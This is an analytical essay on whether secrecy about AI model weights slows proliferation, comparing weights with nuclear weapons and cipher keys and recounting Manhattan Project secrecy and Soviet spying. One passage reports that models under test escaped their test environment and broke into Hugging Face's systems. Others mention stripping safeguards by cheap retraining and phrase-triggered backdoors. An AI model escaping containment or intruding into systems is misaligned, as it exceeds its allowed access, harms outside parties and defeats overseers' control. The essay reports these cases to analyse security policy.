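# Whether secrecy protects AI model weights, and how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

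## Model weights, nuclear weapons and why they are compared

The AI model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer sets during long and expensive training. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret, and the United States government has begun to restrict who may use some models at all. This is partly to slow proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, firms or people. People most often cite nuclear weapons as the precedent.

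Supporters of secrecy point out that nine states have nuclear weapons, more than eighty years after the first bomb. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy predicted fifteen to twenty-five within a decade, according to a *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026 (the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried it in Russian). Supporters reason that the bomb spread slowly because the United States hid its designs, so hiding the strongest models should make AI spread slowly too. Sceptics answer that secrets leak, as they did when Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. They add that a government that stole a full set of bomb drawings still needed uranium ore and a factory complex to use them, while software has no obvious equivalent barrier. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes this as a lack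 of "excludable inputs", meaning ingredients that a few holders can deny to everyone else.

The fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons is weak evidence for secrecy, though. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation*, most countries weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a bomb and decided not to build one. The essay in Minval gives examples. American pressure, combined with security guarantees, ended the programmes of South Korea and Taiwan. Sweden and Switzerland gave up because of the expense. South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them. None of these countries stopped because it didn't know how a bomb works, and four states that wanted one badly enough (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) got it. A count of nuclear states doesn't distinguish governments that could not build a bomb from those that chose not to, and secrecy can explain only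 the first group.

### Weights, training and inference

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, in which the weights are the multipliers. A leading model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and engineers don't choose any of them by hand.

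Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a passage, looks at the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and takes minus the logarithm of that probability as the error. If the model gave the right token a probability near 1, the error is near zero; if it gave the token almost no chance, the error is large. Calculus then yields, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error, and the program shifts every weight a little that way:

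new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the error, ∂L/∂w is how fast the error changes with that weight, and η is the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and graded attempts at tasks, until it follows instructions and can do jobs such as writing software.

Running the finished model, which is called inference, doesn't change the weights and takes far less computation than training. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six per weight for every token of training text, because working out the corrections to the weights takes roughly twice as many operations as making the prediction. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5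 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁴. The developer could generate some 45 billion such answers with the computation used for that one training run. This figure leaves out the computation used in failed experiments before the run.

The file is small compared with what went into making it. At two bytes per weight, the 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive. One or two servers with high-end chips can hold the model in memory and run it. Serving hundreds of millions of users costs a company enormous sums, as would running ten thousand copies at once for an attacker, but a thief who wants only one working copy can avoid nearly all of that expense.

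### How a fission bomb is made

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus splits and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Fissile material here means either of these substances in a form pure enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. A bomb also needs enough of it in one place, because too many neutrons escape through the surface of a small lump. The critical mass for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms of uranium-235 or 10 kilograms of plutonium-239, though bomb designers can use less.

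Getting the material is the laborious part, and most of the Manhattan Project's money went towards it. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves identically in chemical reactions and weighs about one per cent more. Enrichment uses that small difference in weight to raise the share of uranium-235. In a modern plant, fast-spinning centrifuges drive the heavier molecules of a uranium gas outwards. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so the gas has to go through long chains of them. Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, compared with the 3 to 5 per cent typical in power stations.

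Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. In a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239 over several days. A chemical plant then dissolves the used fuel and separates out the plutonium, a step called reprocessing.

Once builders have the fissile material, they have to bring it together faster than the chain reaction can blow it apart. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium down a barrel into another, so that the two together exceed the critical mass. The method is simple enough that the United States used it on Hiroshima without a prior test explosion. It doesn't work with plutonium, because reactor-made plutonium always contains some plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons that would start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully met. A plutonium bomb therefore needs implosion, in which explosives all around a ball of plutonium go off at the same instant and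 squeeze it until it is dense enough to explode. The timing and the shape of the explosive charges are hard to get right, and the American designers did test this method, in New Mexico in July 1945, before the attack on Nagasaki.

The dependence on special material also gives inspectors something to look for. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that a country can run reactors for electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel, so these two activities distinguish a weapons programme from a peaceful one. They see no comparable line between peaceful and harmful AI. A model that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent. But Klyman and Piliero overstate how sharp the nuclear line is, since France reprocesses fuel for its power stations and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Even so,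 inspectors can recognise a centrifuge hall because it is a large building full of unusual equipment.

### Theft and replication

The ingredients on each side line up roughly as follows.

| What a newcomer needs | Fission bomb | Advanced AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Design knowledge | Physics of the chain reaction; gun-type and implosion designs | Training methods and other algorithmic insights |
| Practised skill | Metalworking, explosives, running reactors and separation plants | Preparing data, running thousands of chips together, diagnosing failed runs |
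| Inputs | Uranium ore, then fissile material | Training data and computing power |
| Plant | Enrichment plants, or reactors and reprocessing works | Data centres and their electricity supply |
| Finished product | A bomb, which explodes once | Weights, which anyone holding them can copy |

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons usually treat chips as the equivalent of uranium. The comparison is weakest for the weights themselves. A thief who steals a bomb has only one bomb, and a thief who steals a blueprint can copy it but still has to do all the industrial work. Stolen weights are as easy to copy as a blueprint, and the industrial work has already been done. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing hardware, concede that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could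 undermine controls on chips.

Theft therefore needs to be distinguished from replication. Theft means taking the developer's own copy of the model, while replication means reaching similar capability by training another one. Poor computer security is not evidence that rivals will catch up through their own training, and rivals catching up does not make it pointless to guard the weights, though people who argue about AI secrecy often make one of these inferences. A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still see a competitor train an equally good model six months later, or it could have a model that no competitor could match for years and lose it to theft in an afternoon.

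Whether a developer can prevent the theft of its weights is a separate question from how long a rival would need to replicate the model with its own staff, data and chips. Preventing theft means guarding the weights as a cryptographer guards a key, the only part of a cipher that should need to stay secret under Kerckhoffs's principle. Spying can also help a rival replicate a technology without stealing the finished product. Soviet agents brought home bomb designs, but Soviet industry still had to make the plutonium. Similarly, someone who steals an AI company's training code but not its weights still has to train the model.

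For a rival willing to use either route, the quicker one sets the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in the follower's hands:

lag = the smaller of (time to steal, time to replicate)

A developer's lead over a rival lasts until the rival steals the weights or trains an equivalent model, whichever happens first. If the rival could train an equivalent in six months, even perfect security protects the lead for at most six months. A three-year engineering lead shrinks to a week if the rival could steal the file in that time. This rule doesn't cover developers that publish their weights, because rivals can then use the model without stealing or rebuilding it. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models one generation behind the best were already free to download.

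### Who draws the comparison, and for what

Almost everyone who has run a large AI company has compared AI to nuclear weapons or nuclear power, but they do so for different reasons, and most are not arguing for secrecy.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, uses the comparison to argue for a regulator. In 2023 he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a post that Hatz cites as a leading proposal for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that no material goes into weapons. According to Klyman and Piliero, Altman has also suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. AI Frontiers reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked about J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the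 bomb. Hassabis did not explicitly endorse the parallel, but he called for an international institution and gave the IAEA as a guide. Inspections like the IAEA's depend on states declaring their material and letting outsiders count it, which is close to the opposite of keeping everything secret.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic seems to be thinking of the danger of the technology itself. According to the essay in Minval, he recommends Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to employees, has likened himself to the physicist Leo Szilard, and has described the most powerful models as nuclear material that someone could turn into weapons. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the same essay, gives the same version of the remark. Both are translations and neither names the occasion, so his exact words may have been different. If he is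 quoted accurately, his comparison is more careful than most, because it likens the model to plutonium, the material a bomb-maker needs, rather than to the bomb.

People in Washington have often used the comparison to argue for developing AI quickly. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* cites a congressional advisory commission on China, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

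Of those who make the comparison, CIA director John Ratcliffe comes closest to defending the withholding of models. On June 30, 2026, he told a conference held by Amazon's cloud business that it was "not misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* reports that on June 12 the government had used an export control to force Anthropic to cut off access to its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By the time of the speech, it had let only a small group of American partners back onto Mythos 5, and critics were calling the orders a disguised licensing scheme. The newspaper interprets the speech as a tacit defence of that policy.

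Ratcliffe's comparison is about how dangerous the models are. If he is right, governments have a strong reason to want to contain them, but containment might not work. Anthrax, for example, is dangerous, but it is hard to contain because it can be grown in a flask.

### What 43 studies made of the analogy

Academic work on the parallel is more varied than the speeches. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two large citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, screened their titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She kept 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only called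 for existing law to cover particular AI applications.

Hatz sorts them into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, where authors draw on the history of the 1930s and 1940s. The second is international security, including proposals to adapt nuclear deterrence so that rival powers threaten each other's AI projects. The third is international institutions and agreements. Authors cite the IAEA most often as a model here, but also criticise it most often, because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where authors borrow from the rules for nuclear power. For example, a developer might have to show in advance that its risks stay below a set limit, or carry insurance against a disaster.

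Studies in the first area offer limited support for secrecy at best. Grace (2015) found that Szilard's campaign to keep fission research out of print before the war had limited or ambiguous success. Ord (2022) is more pessimistic. He concluded from Soviet spying that even with security on the level of Los Alamos, the key ideas of an AI project would escape at a similar rate, leaving rivals close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue that secrecy can also do harm by damaging deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs.

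Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison is useful even though the two technologies are so unlike. Critics often dismiss it because of that difference, and she thinks they miss how most authors use it. The nuclear case gives them a vocabulary for strategic rivalry. It also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as a way of locking in American dominance. And it makes bold proposals sound less eccentric, because serious people once made equally bold ones. None of these uses requires AI to resemble the bomb closely, and learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

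This argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but Hatz's selection of studies favours it. Her review includes only works that take a nuclear case seriously and draw recommendations from it, so it will tend to find the nuclear case useful. She also catalogues the lessons without testing whether they are correct. More important for the argument about secrecy, her defence does not cover applying a nuclear policy directly to AI, which she accepts requires close similarity between the two. The claim that hiding models will delay AI because hiding designs delayed the bomb applies nuclear policy in this way, so it depends on whether the particular parallels in the table hold.

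## Whether secret weights are a case of security through obscurity

"Security through obscurity" means relying on attackers not to know how a system works. Security engineers use the phrase as a criticism, and cryptographers were objecting to the practice long before the discovery of fission. If keeping weights secret is an example of it, the policy is open to a serious objection, regardless of how well secrecy worked for nuclear weapons.

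The charge that secret weights are security through obscurity became prominent in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models and raised the prospect of American restrictions. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by early August. According to the letter, open-source software demonstrated that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and the safety of AI may likewise depend on letting more people test the models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya made the charge more directly in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), arguing that restricting weights is partly security through obscurity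 because it raises costs for weak attackers but does little against anyone who can pay for a training run or steal the result of one.

Many who make this argument stand to gain from it. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia sells chips and benefits from every additional model, while Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to models that only it holds. But Google and OpenAI also signed, and they sell mostly closed models. The signatures are weak evidence of whether the argument is sound.

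### Kerckhoffs's principle

The rule behind the phrase "security through obscurity" comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), an article for French army officers. Kerckhoffs was concerned with a cipher that a whole army would use for years, which he thought a much harder problem than a cipher for a few correspondents. One of his six requirements was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that users could remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they liked. He meant that the tables, code dictionaries and machines should not need secrecy, while the key would stay secret.

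Kerckhoffs's reason was practical. If many officers carry something secret, the enemy may capture a copy in any battle, even if every clerk is honest. For that reason alone he condemned the code dictionary the French army was then using. He also thought the army trusted ciphers that no competent person had tried to break. During the Russo-Turkish war, he recounts, a coded telegram reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try without it, and his son read the message within hours. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to adopt only a method it could teach openly in its schools and let neighbouring countries copy. Officers who had learned to break ciphers would also stop making the mistakes that give away a key.

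The American mathematician Claude Shannon built the same idea into a mathematical theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". He expected readers to find this unrealistic, since codebreakers often don't know which system they face. He replied, in part, that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because a designer has to expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

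His other answer was that any doubt about the system can count as part of the key, which lets us measure how much security a hidden design adds. Suppose a codebreaker can't tell which of three types of cipher produced a message and thinks them equally likely. The search takes three times as long, as if the key were log₂ 3, or about 1.6 binary digits (bits), longer. A designer who instead makes the key two bits longer multiplies the search by four, and can do so again whenever he likes.

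Engineers therefore object to hidden designs for two reasons. The owner can't easily change the design after a leak, since that may mean replacing every machine, and nobody outside has tested it. Engineers usually fix the lack of testing by publishing the design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) gives the example of NIST, the American standards agency, which selects ciphers through competitions that require entrants to publish their full designs. Companies then build the winning ciphers into products whose other details they may keep private.

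Obscurity still has some value. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's job harder, because he first has to work out what he is facing. *Escaping the crowded echo chamber*, an essay on a programmer's blog, compares this to hiding a spare key under the doormat. Some burglars won't look there, and those who do lose time, but it is still better to leave the key with a relative. The objection is to making obscurity the main protection, and an engineer can reasonably add it to defences that would hold without it.

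### The argument against closed weights

Applied to AI, the objection runs as follows:

1. Protection that relies on obscurity fails.
2. Closed weights rely on obscurity.
3. So closing the weights fails as protection.

Obscurity often works for a while, and that may be enough for people who want to slow proliferation. Kerckhoffs faced a similar argument about military ciphers. Some authorities held that a battlefield cipher only needed to last three or four hours, because orders soon go out of date. He replied that some messages matter for much longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. His reply partly applies to AI, since a stolen model keeps working. But delaying proliferation by a year may be worthwhile even if the secret then comes out.

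The claim that closed weights rely on obscurity is the more doubtful one. It holds if weights are like the design of a cipher rather than its key. There is a fair case that they are, because a file of weights, like Kerckhoffs's code dictionary, is bulky, its owners can't change it at will, and every copy has to stay secret. A company with many users also needs copies on many servers. But the army had to give its dictionary to everyone who used it, whereas a developer's customers send in questions and get back answers without ever holding the file.

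### Weights compared with a key

A modern cipher typically has a key of up to 256 bits. As with a set of weights, the owner wants to keep the key secret even when everything else is known, but the two have little else in common.

The owner of a leaked key can replace it almost instantly. A spy can still read any old messages he recorded, but new ones are safe. A developer whose weights leak can train another model at great expense, but the thief's copy will still work as well as it did before. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* quotes Amodei making this point about published models: "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". The companies' open letter concedes this, and stolen weights cannot be withdrawn either.

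A key also takes up only 32 bytes, so an engineer can seal it inside a chip that never outputs it. The 800-gigabyte model in the earlier example is 25 billion times as large, and the chips that run it have to work on the whole file.

Weights also differ from an encryption key because they are valuable in themselves. A key only protects something else, so a thief who has the key to a bank's records gains nothing without access to the records.

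Weights differ decisively from encryption keys because a rival can get the benefit of a model without getting its weights. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would take about 2 × 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one. A key with even one wrong bit produces gibberish. By contrast, a developer that repeated its own training run from different random starting weights would get a different file but a model about as good, so a rival AI company doesn't need the same weights.

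The rival would have to train its own model, which for the 800-gigabyte model took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 2⁸⁵. If one operation counts as one guess, closed weights protect against an imitator about as well as an 85-bit key protects against a codebreaker, and NIST asks for at least 112 bits. The comparison is crude, since it leaves out the skill and data that a training run needs, but it correctly suggests that training is too expensive for a hobbyist and affordable for a company with a large data centre.

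The developer's own product may also help the imitator. Engineers design a good cipher so that a codebreaker can study any number of encrypted messages without learning the key, but a model's answers are useful for training another model, which is called distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says closed models have led the best open ones by about six months for several years. But Axios reports that American officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American models, so some of the catching up may not be independent work.

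As far as theft is concerned, closed weights are not inherently a case of security through obscurity. The weights are like the message that a cipher protects, and Kerckhoffs did not object to keeping messages secret. A developer could encrypt the weights with a public cipher, allow only certain machines to decrypt them, and publish a description of the whole arrangement. A developer that relied on nobody knowing which building the file was in would be relying on obscurity, although both developers' weights are closed.

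A capability that others can replicate through their own work has the same weakness as a secret design, so Shannon's advice to expect eventual discovery applies to it. Better security would not prevent such replication. Mishcon de Reya is right that keeping the weights closed does little against a rival with the money to train a model, but it is a mistake to blame bad security for this.

### Weights, methods and defences

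A developer can publish a model's weights, the methods that produced them or the defences around them while keeping the others secret. The American government made a similar division in 1945, when it published the Smyth Report on the general science of the atomic bomb but withheld much of the engineering. People who call AI secrecy "obscurity" tend to treat the weights, methods and defences as a single secret.

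Kerckhoffs's principle applies directly to the defences. A developer should build its access controls, encryption and monitoring on the assumption that a thief knows how they work. The principle requires only that assumption, which a cautious company could make without publishing anything. But Kerckhoffs also argued for open teaching, which is a reason to let outsiders examine the defences while passwords and keys stay secret. Some material to work from is already public, such as the five security levels that the research organisation RAND has proposed for weights. Hall and colleagues would add that a developer should say which attacks its defences are not built to stop, so that others can plan for them.

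Some defences lose their value when people know the details. Hall and colleagues write that once people know the measures developers use to train and judge models, they may game them. Hall and colleagues find no good parallel for this in security research. The filters that screen users' requests for dangerous help may have the same problem, but a developer can still show the filters to selected testers.

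Training methods differ because they don't protect anything. A company hides them so that rivals take longer to catch up, and Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't apply to that. The principle also doesn't require a company to publish its weights.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why publishing a model's weights should be distinguished from opening a developer's security to outside review. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. The firm treats this as evidence against relying on closed models, and it does show that a closed model can do damage. But the failure was in the test environment and the monitoring. Publishing the weights would not have fixed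 either, but an outside review of the test environment might have found the flaw.

Mishcon de Reya makes better use of the analogy with cryptography by applying it to the potential victims. A bank should assume that criminals will have capable AI and build systems that withstand it, just as a cryptographer assumes that the enemy has the algorithm. This is sound advice for software, which its makers can repair, but it is harder to follow in biology. In its July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to organise even in the best case. As Anthropic acknowledges, whether models can do this has to be tested. If they can, hospitals could assume that an attacker has the model and still have no vaccine.

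### Whether many eyes find the flaws

Supporters of open weights have another argument from software, which doesn't depend on calling secrecy obscurity. Open-source programmers say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Somebody reads the code, finds the faulty line, works out why it is wrong and sends in a correction, which the maintainers accept and users install. Hall and colleagues call this "security by transparency", and credit it with finding and fixing flaws faster than closed development. They also report the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that it works only if people really study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly.

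Model weights can't be read line by line like source code. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from Nigerian English in the training text, but an outsider without that text can only guess. The paper compares a finished model to a cake, because nobody can work out from a cake its exact ingredients and how the baker combined them. Outsiders also can't submit corrections as they would for open-source software, because they can't predict what else a change to the weights will do.

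Nobel and colleagues go too far when they conclude that outsiders must wait for the original developer to fix most deep flaws. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, and they note that people have removed a model's safeguards this way for less than $200. If outsiders can remove behaviour that cheaply, they can presumably add it too.

The greater difficulty is getting people to install the fix. An ordinary software bug puts the person running the program at risk, so that person wants the update. But if a model's flaw is that it will help with a cyberattack, the person running it may be the attacker, who will keep the old version. The developer of a closed model can fix it on its own servers for every user. Downloadable weights also undermine the usual practice of disclosure, in which a researcher tells the developer about a flaw privately and delays publishing so that the developer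 has time to fix it. No delay is long enough to fix every copy that people have already downloaded. Hall and colleagues cite Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better analogy for AI than computer security, because biological vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix.

The benefit of outside testing does carry over to model weights. Outsiders with the weights can try to misuse a model in ways its developer didn't think of, and their findings can improve other models too. Testing through a company's website is more limited, and Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage it. This is a good argument for giving researchers more access, which a developer can do without releasing the weights to everyone.

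Even with full access to a model's weights, it is hard to tell whether someone tampered with its training so that it misbehaves only when given a particular phrase. Inspecting billions of numbers is unlikely to reveal this. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to a security company that had called weights impossible to inspect, argues that the remedy is proof of where a model came from: a verified history, reproducible training, and a way to detect later changes. Most of that evidence concerns the data and methods, so a developer can publish its weights without supplying any of it.

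Hall and colleagues' main case study also gives a reason for caution about releasing weights. Companies and public bodies once published sensitive records, including Netflix viewing histories, believing that removing names made them anonymous. Researchers then showed openly how to identify the people in them, which led organisations to be more careful. This is how security by transparency should work, but nobody could take back the records already published. It is therefore sensible to let outsiders attack a model's safeguards before deciding whether to release its weights.

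## What secrecy about nuclear knowledge achieved

Shannon told designers to expect the enemy to learn how their system works eventually. Anyone hoping to slow proliferation needs to know how long that takes, and the atomic bomb is the best-documented case. The United States had several different things to hide: the basic physics, the fact that a bomb was possible, the use of plutonium, and the design of the implosion bomb. The physics had been published before the war began. Implosion stayed officially secret until 1951, although Soviet scientists had a detailed description of it by the end of 1945.

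### Szilard's campaign against publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons in 1933, before anyone knew of a nuclear process that could sustain one. He patented the idea and transferred the patent to the British Navy to keep it secret. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission and published almost at once. Szilard, by then in the United States, saw that fission might release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. He decided to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the physicists he thought most likely to notice the same thing, to keep quiet about it. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had the idea independently within about a week of one another.

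Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and published papers in *Nature* on March 18 and April 22, 1939. The second paper showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On April 29 the *New York Times* discussed the possibility of large fission explosions. The same day, German officials met secretly to discuss fission, and a secret project in the war office followed immediately.

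Even in better health, Szilard probably could not have kept the idea of a neutron chain reaction secret much longer, because an idea stays secret for only about as long as it takes another competent person to think of it. In the six years before Hahn's discovery of fission became public, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of such a reaction. Once physicists knew about fission, the best of them thought of it within days.

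Szilard had more success later, when he stopped Fermi from publishing results on graphite, which slows neutrons down in a reactor so that they cause more fission. He also stopped another physicist, Louis Turner, from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, gave up on it, and spent the war depending on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's paper might have corrected their mistake, but they could also have missed it. Soviet physicists had published the right answer about graphite in *Physical Review*, a leading American journal, in 1940, and Ord finds that the countries that needed it seem not to have noticed.

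In 1940 a team at Berkeley published its discovery of neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium, and other atomic scientists protested. The team was more careful when it found plutonium itself the following winter. It wrote up the discovery for *Physical Review* but held the letters back until 1946, according to a 2021 review in *Inference* of *Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy. By then German and British physicists had each worked out from theory that the new element should be suitable for a bomb. Soviet physicists had not, even though the neptunium paper was available to them. They went back to it only after learning about plutonium from spies in 1943.

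### The secret that a bomb was possible

In 1939 nobody knew whether a bomb would take years or decades to build, or whether it would be too heavy to carry. That May the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate that the critical mass was 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that "a pound or two" of fairly pure uranium-235 would be enough. Their figure was too low but far closer to the truth. They put it in a secret memorandum to the British government, so anyone relying on the journals still had Perrin's figure.

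Ord compares a government deciding whether to pursue an atomic bomb to a bidder in an auction where everyone pays and the losers get nothing. It hesitates because it could spend a fortune and end up without a weapon. Learning that a bomb works removes much of the risk. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, after its spies reported that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima. The bombing showed every government in the world that the weapon worked.

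Soviet scientists noticed that well-known American physicists and chemists were no longer publishing. Ord dates this to 1940. The most famous case is from early 1942, when Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the air force, searched the journals for responses to a discovery he had published two years before. He found none, saw that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided this. It could have let the scientists publish harmless papers, but that would have taken time from people it badly needed. In any case, Moscow learned little from the silence that its spies were not already reporting.

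### The Smyth Report

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, knew that its scientists would disperse after the war and that many of them would talk. He wanted a clear limit on what people could say, so he commissioned an official history, the *Smyth Report* (1945), from the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves's foreword threatened anyone who disclosed more than the report did with prosecution under the Espionage Act. Smyth also wanted the report to give citizens the facts they needed to judge nuclear policy. The government gave it to the press on August 11, 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and to the public on August 12, so histories differ on the release date.

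The report described how the project enriched uranium, built reactors and made plutonium. It left out implosion and most of the metallurgy. The physicist Frank von Hippel explains that officials guarded the details because they thought they could not hide the basic science or the general nature of such large industrial projects.

Critics at the time thought this was the wrong way round, because a country that knows which methods worked can find out the details as it goes along and avoid spending years on a method that fails. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that the historian Michael Gordin largely agrees with them. In his account, Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers they drafted into the project. Ord thinks the Soviet Union gained relatively little from the report because spies had already supplied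 much of the same information. Gordin and Ord could both be right, since only a few senior people were allowed to read the spies' papers, while anyone could have a copy of the published American report.

The first edition of the report, of around 1,000 copies, mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly prevented the reactors at Hanford, the plutonium plant, from operating. Some fission products absorb neutrons, and if enough of them build up, the chain reaction stops. Someone apparently decided to remove the sentence about poisoning from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but they included the sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that a Soviet specialist had compared the two editions closely.

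According to Ord, deleting the sentence alerted the Soviets to the importance of poisoning. Anyone with the first edition could still read it, and by deleting it the censors singled out one line in a long book as worth hiding. The translation proves that the Soviets noticed the sentence, but not how much trouble it saved them.

American officials worried about who wrote on a subject as well as what they wrote. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over nuclear weapons work from the army, made *Scientific American* destroy several thousand copies of an issue with an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The reviewer in *Inference*, who knew Bethe, says that nobody was more careful about secrets. But the commission thought that the mere existence of an article on this topic by someone so eminent revealed information.

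### What the spies delivered

At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, Groves's men listened to telephone calls and read the mail. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out that they caught no spies there. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. Investigators identified him only in 1949, with the help of decoded Soviet cables. Ted Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York. Both men had access to the secrets because their jobs required it, so neither had to break in.

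Most of the spies acted out of political conviction, and they were helping a wartime ally. Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money and found that appeals to the good of the world worked better. The Soviets sent the stolen papers home through the same airfield as official American aid, and called them "Super Lend-Lease" after the aid programme.

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, noted in 1944 that his latest batch of intelligence came to about 3,000 pages, and a later Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000. The material included designs for the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and summaries of 237 secret research papers. Fuchs and Hall each supplied an account of the implosion bomb. The second account was valuable because Soviet officials feared that the FBI had planted a false design, and two spies working separately were unlikely to pass on the same fabrication.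 The scientists also needed the confirmation because they had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested on August 29, 1949 was a copy of the American one.

Ord lists when the spies supplied each important piece of information. Comparing those dates with when the same information became public gives a rough upper limit on how much advance notice the spying provided.

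| Information | Soviet spies supplied it | It became public |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's scientists thought a bomb feasible | September 1941 | August 1945, through Hiroshima |
| A reactor can run on unenriched uranium | March 1943 | August 1945, in the Smyth Report |
| A reactor makes plutonium, which works in a bomb | March 1943 | August 1945, in the Smyth Report |
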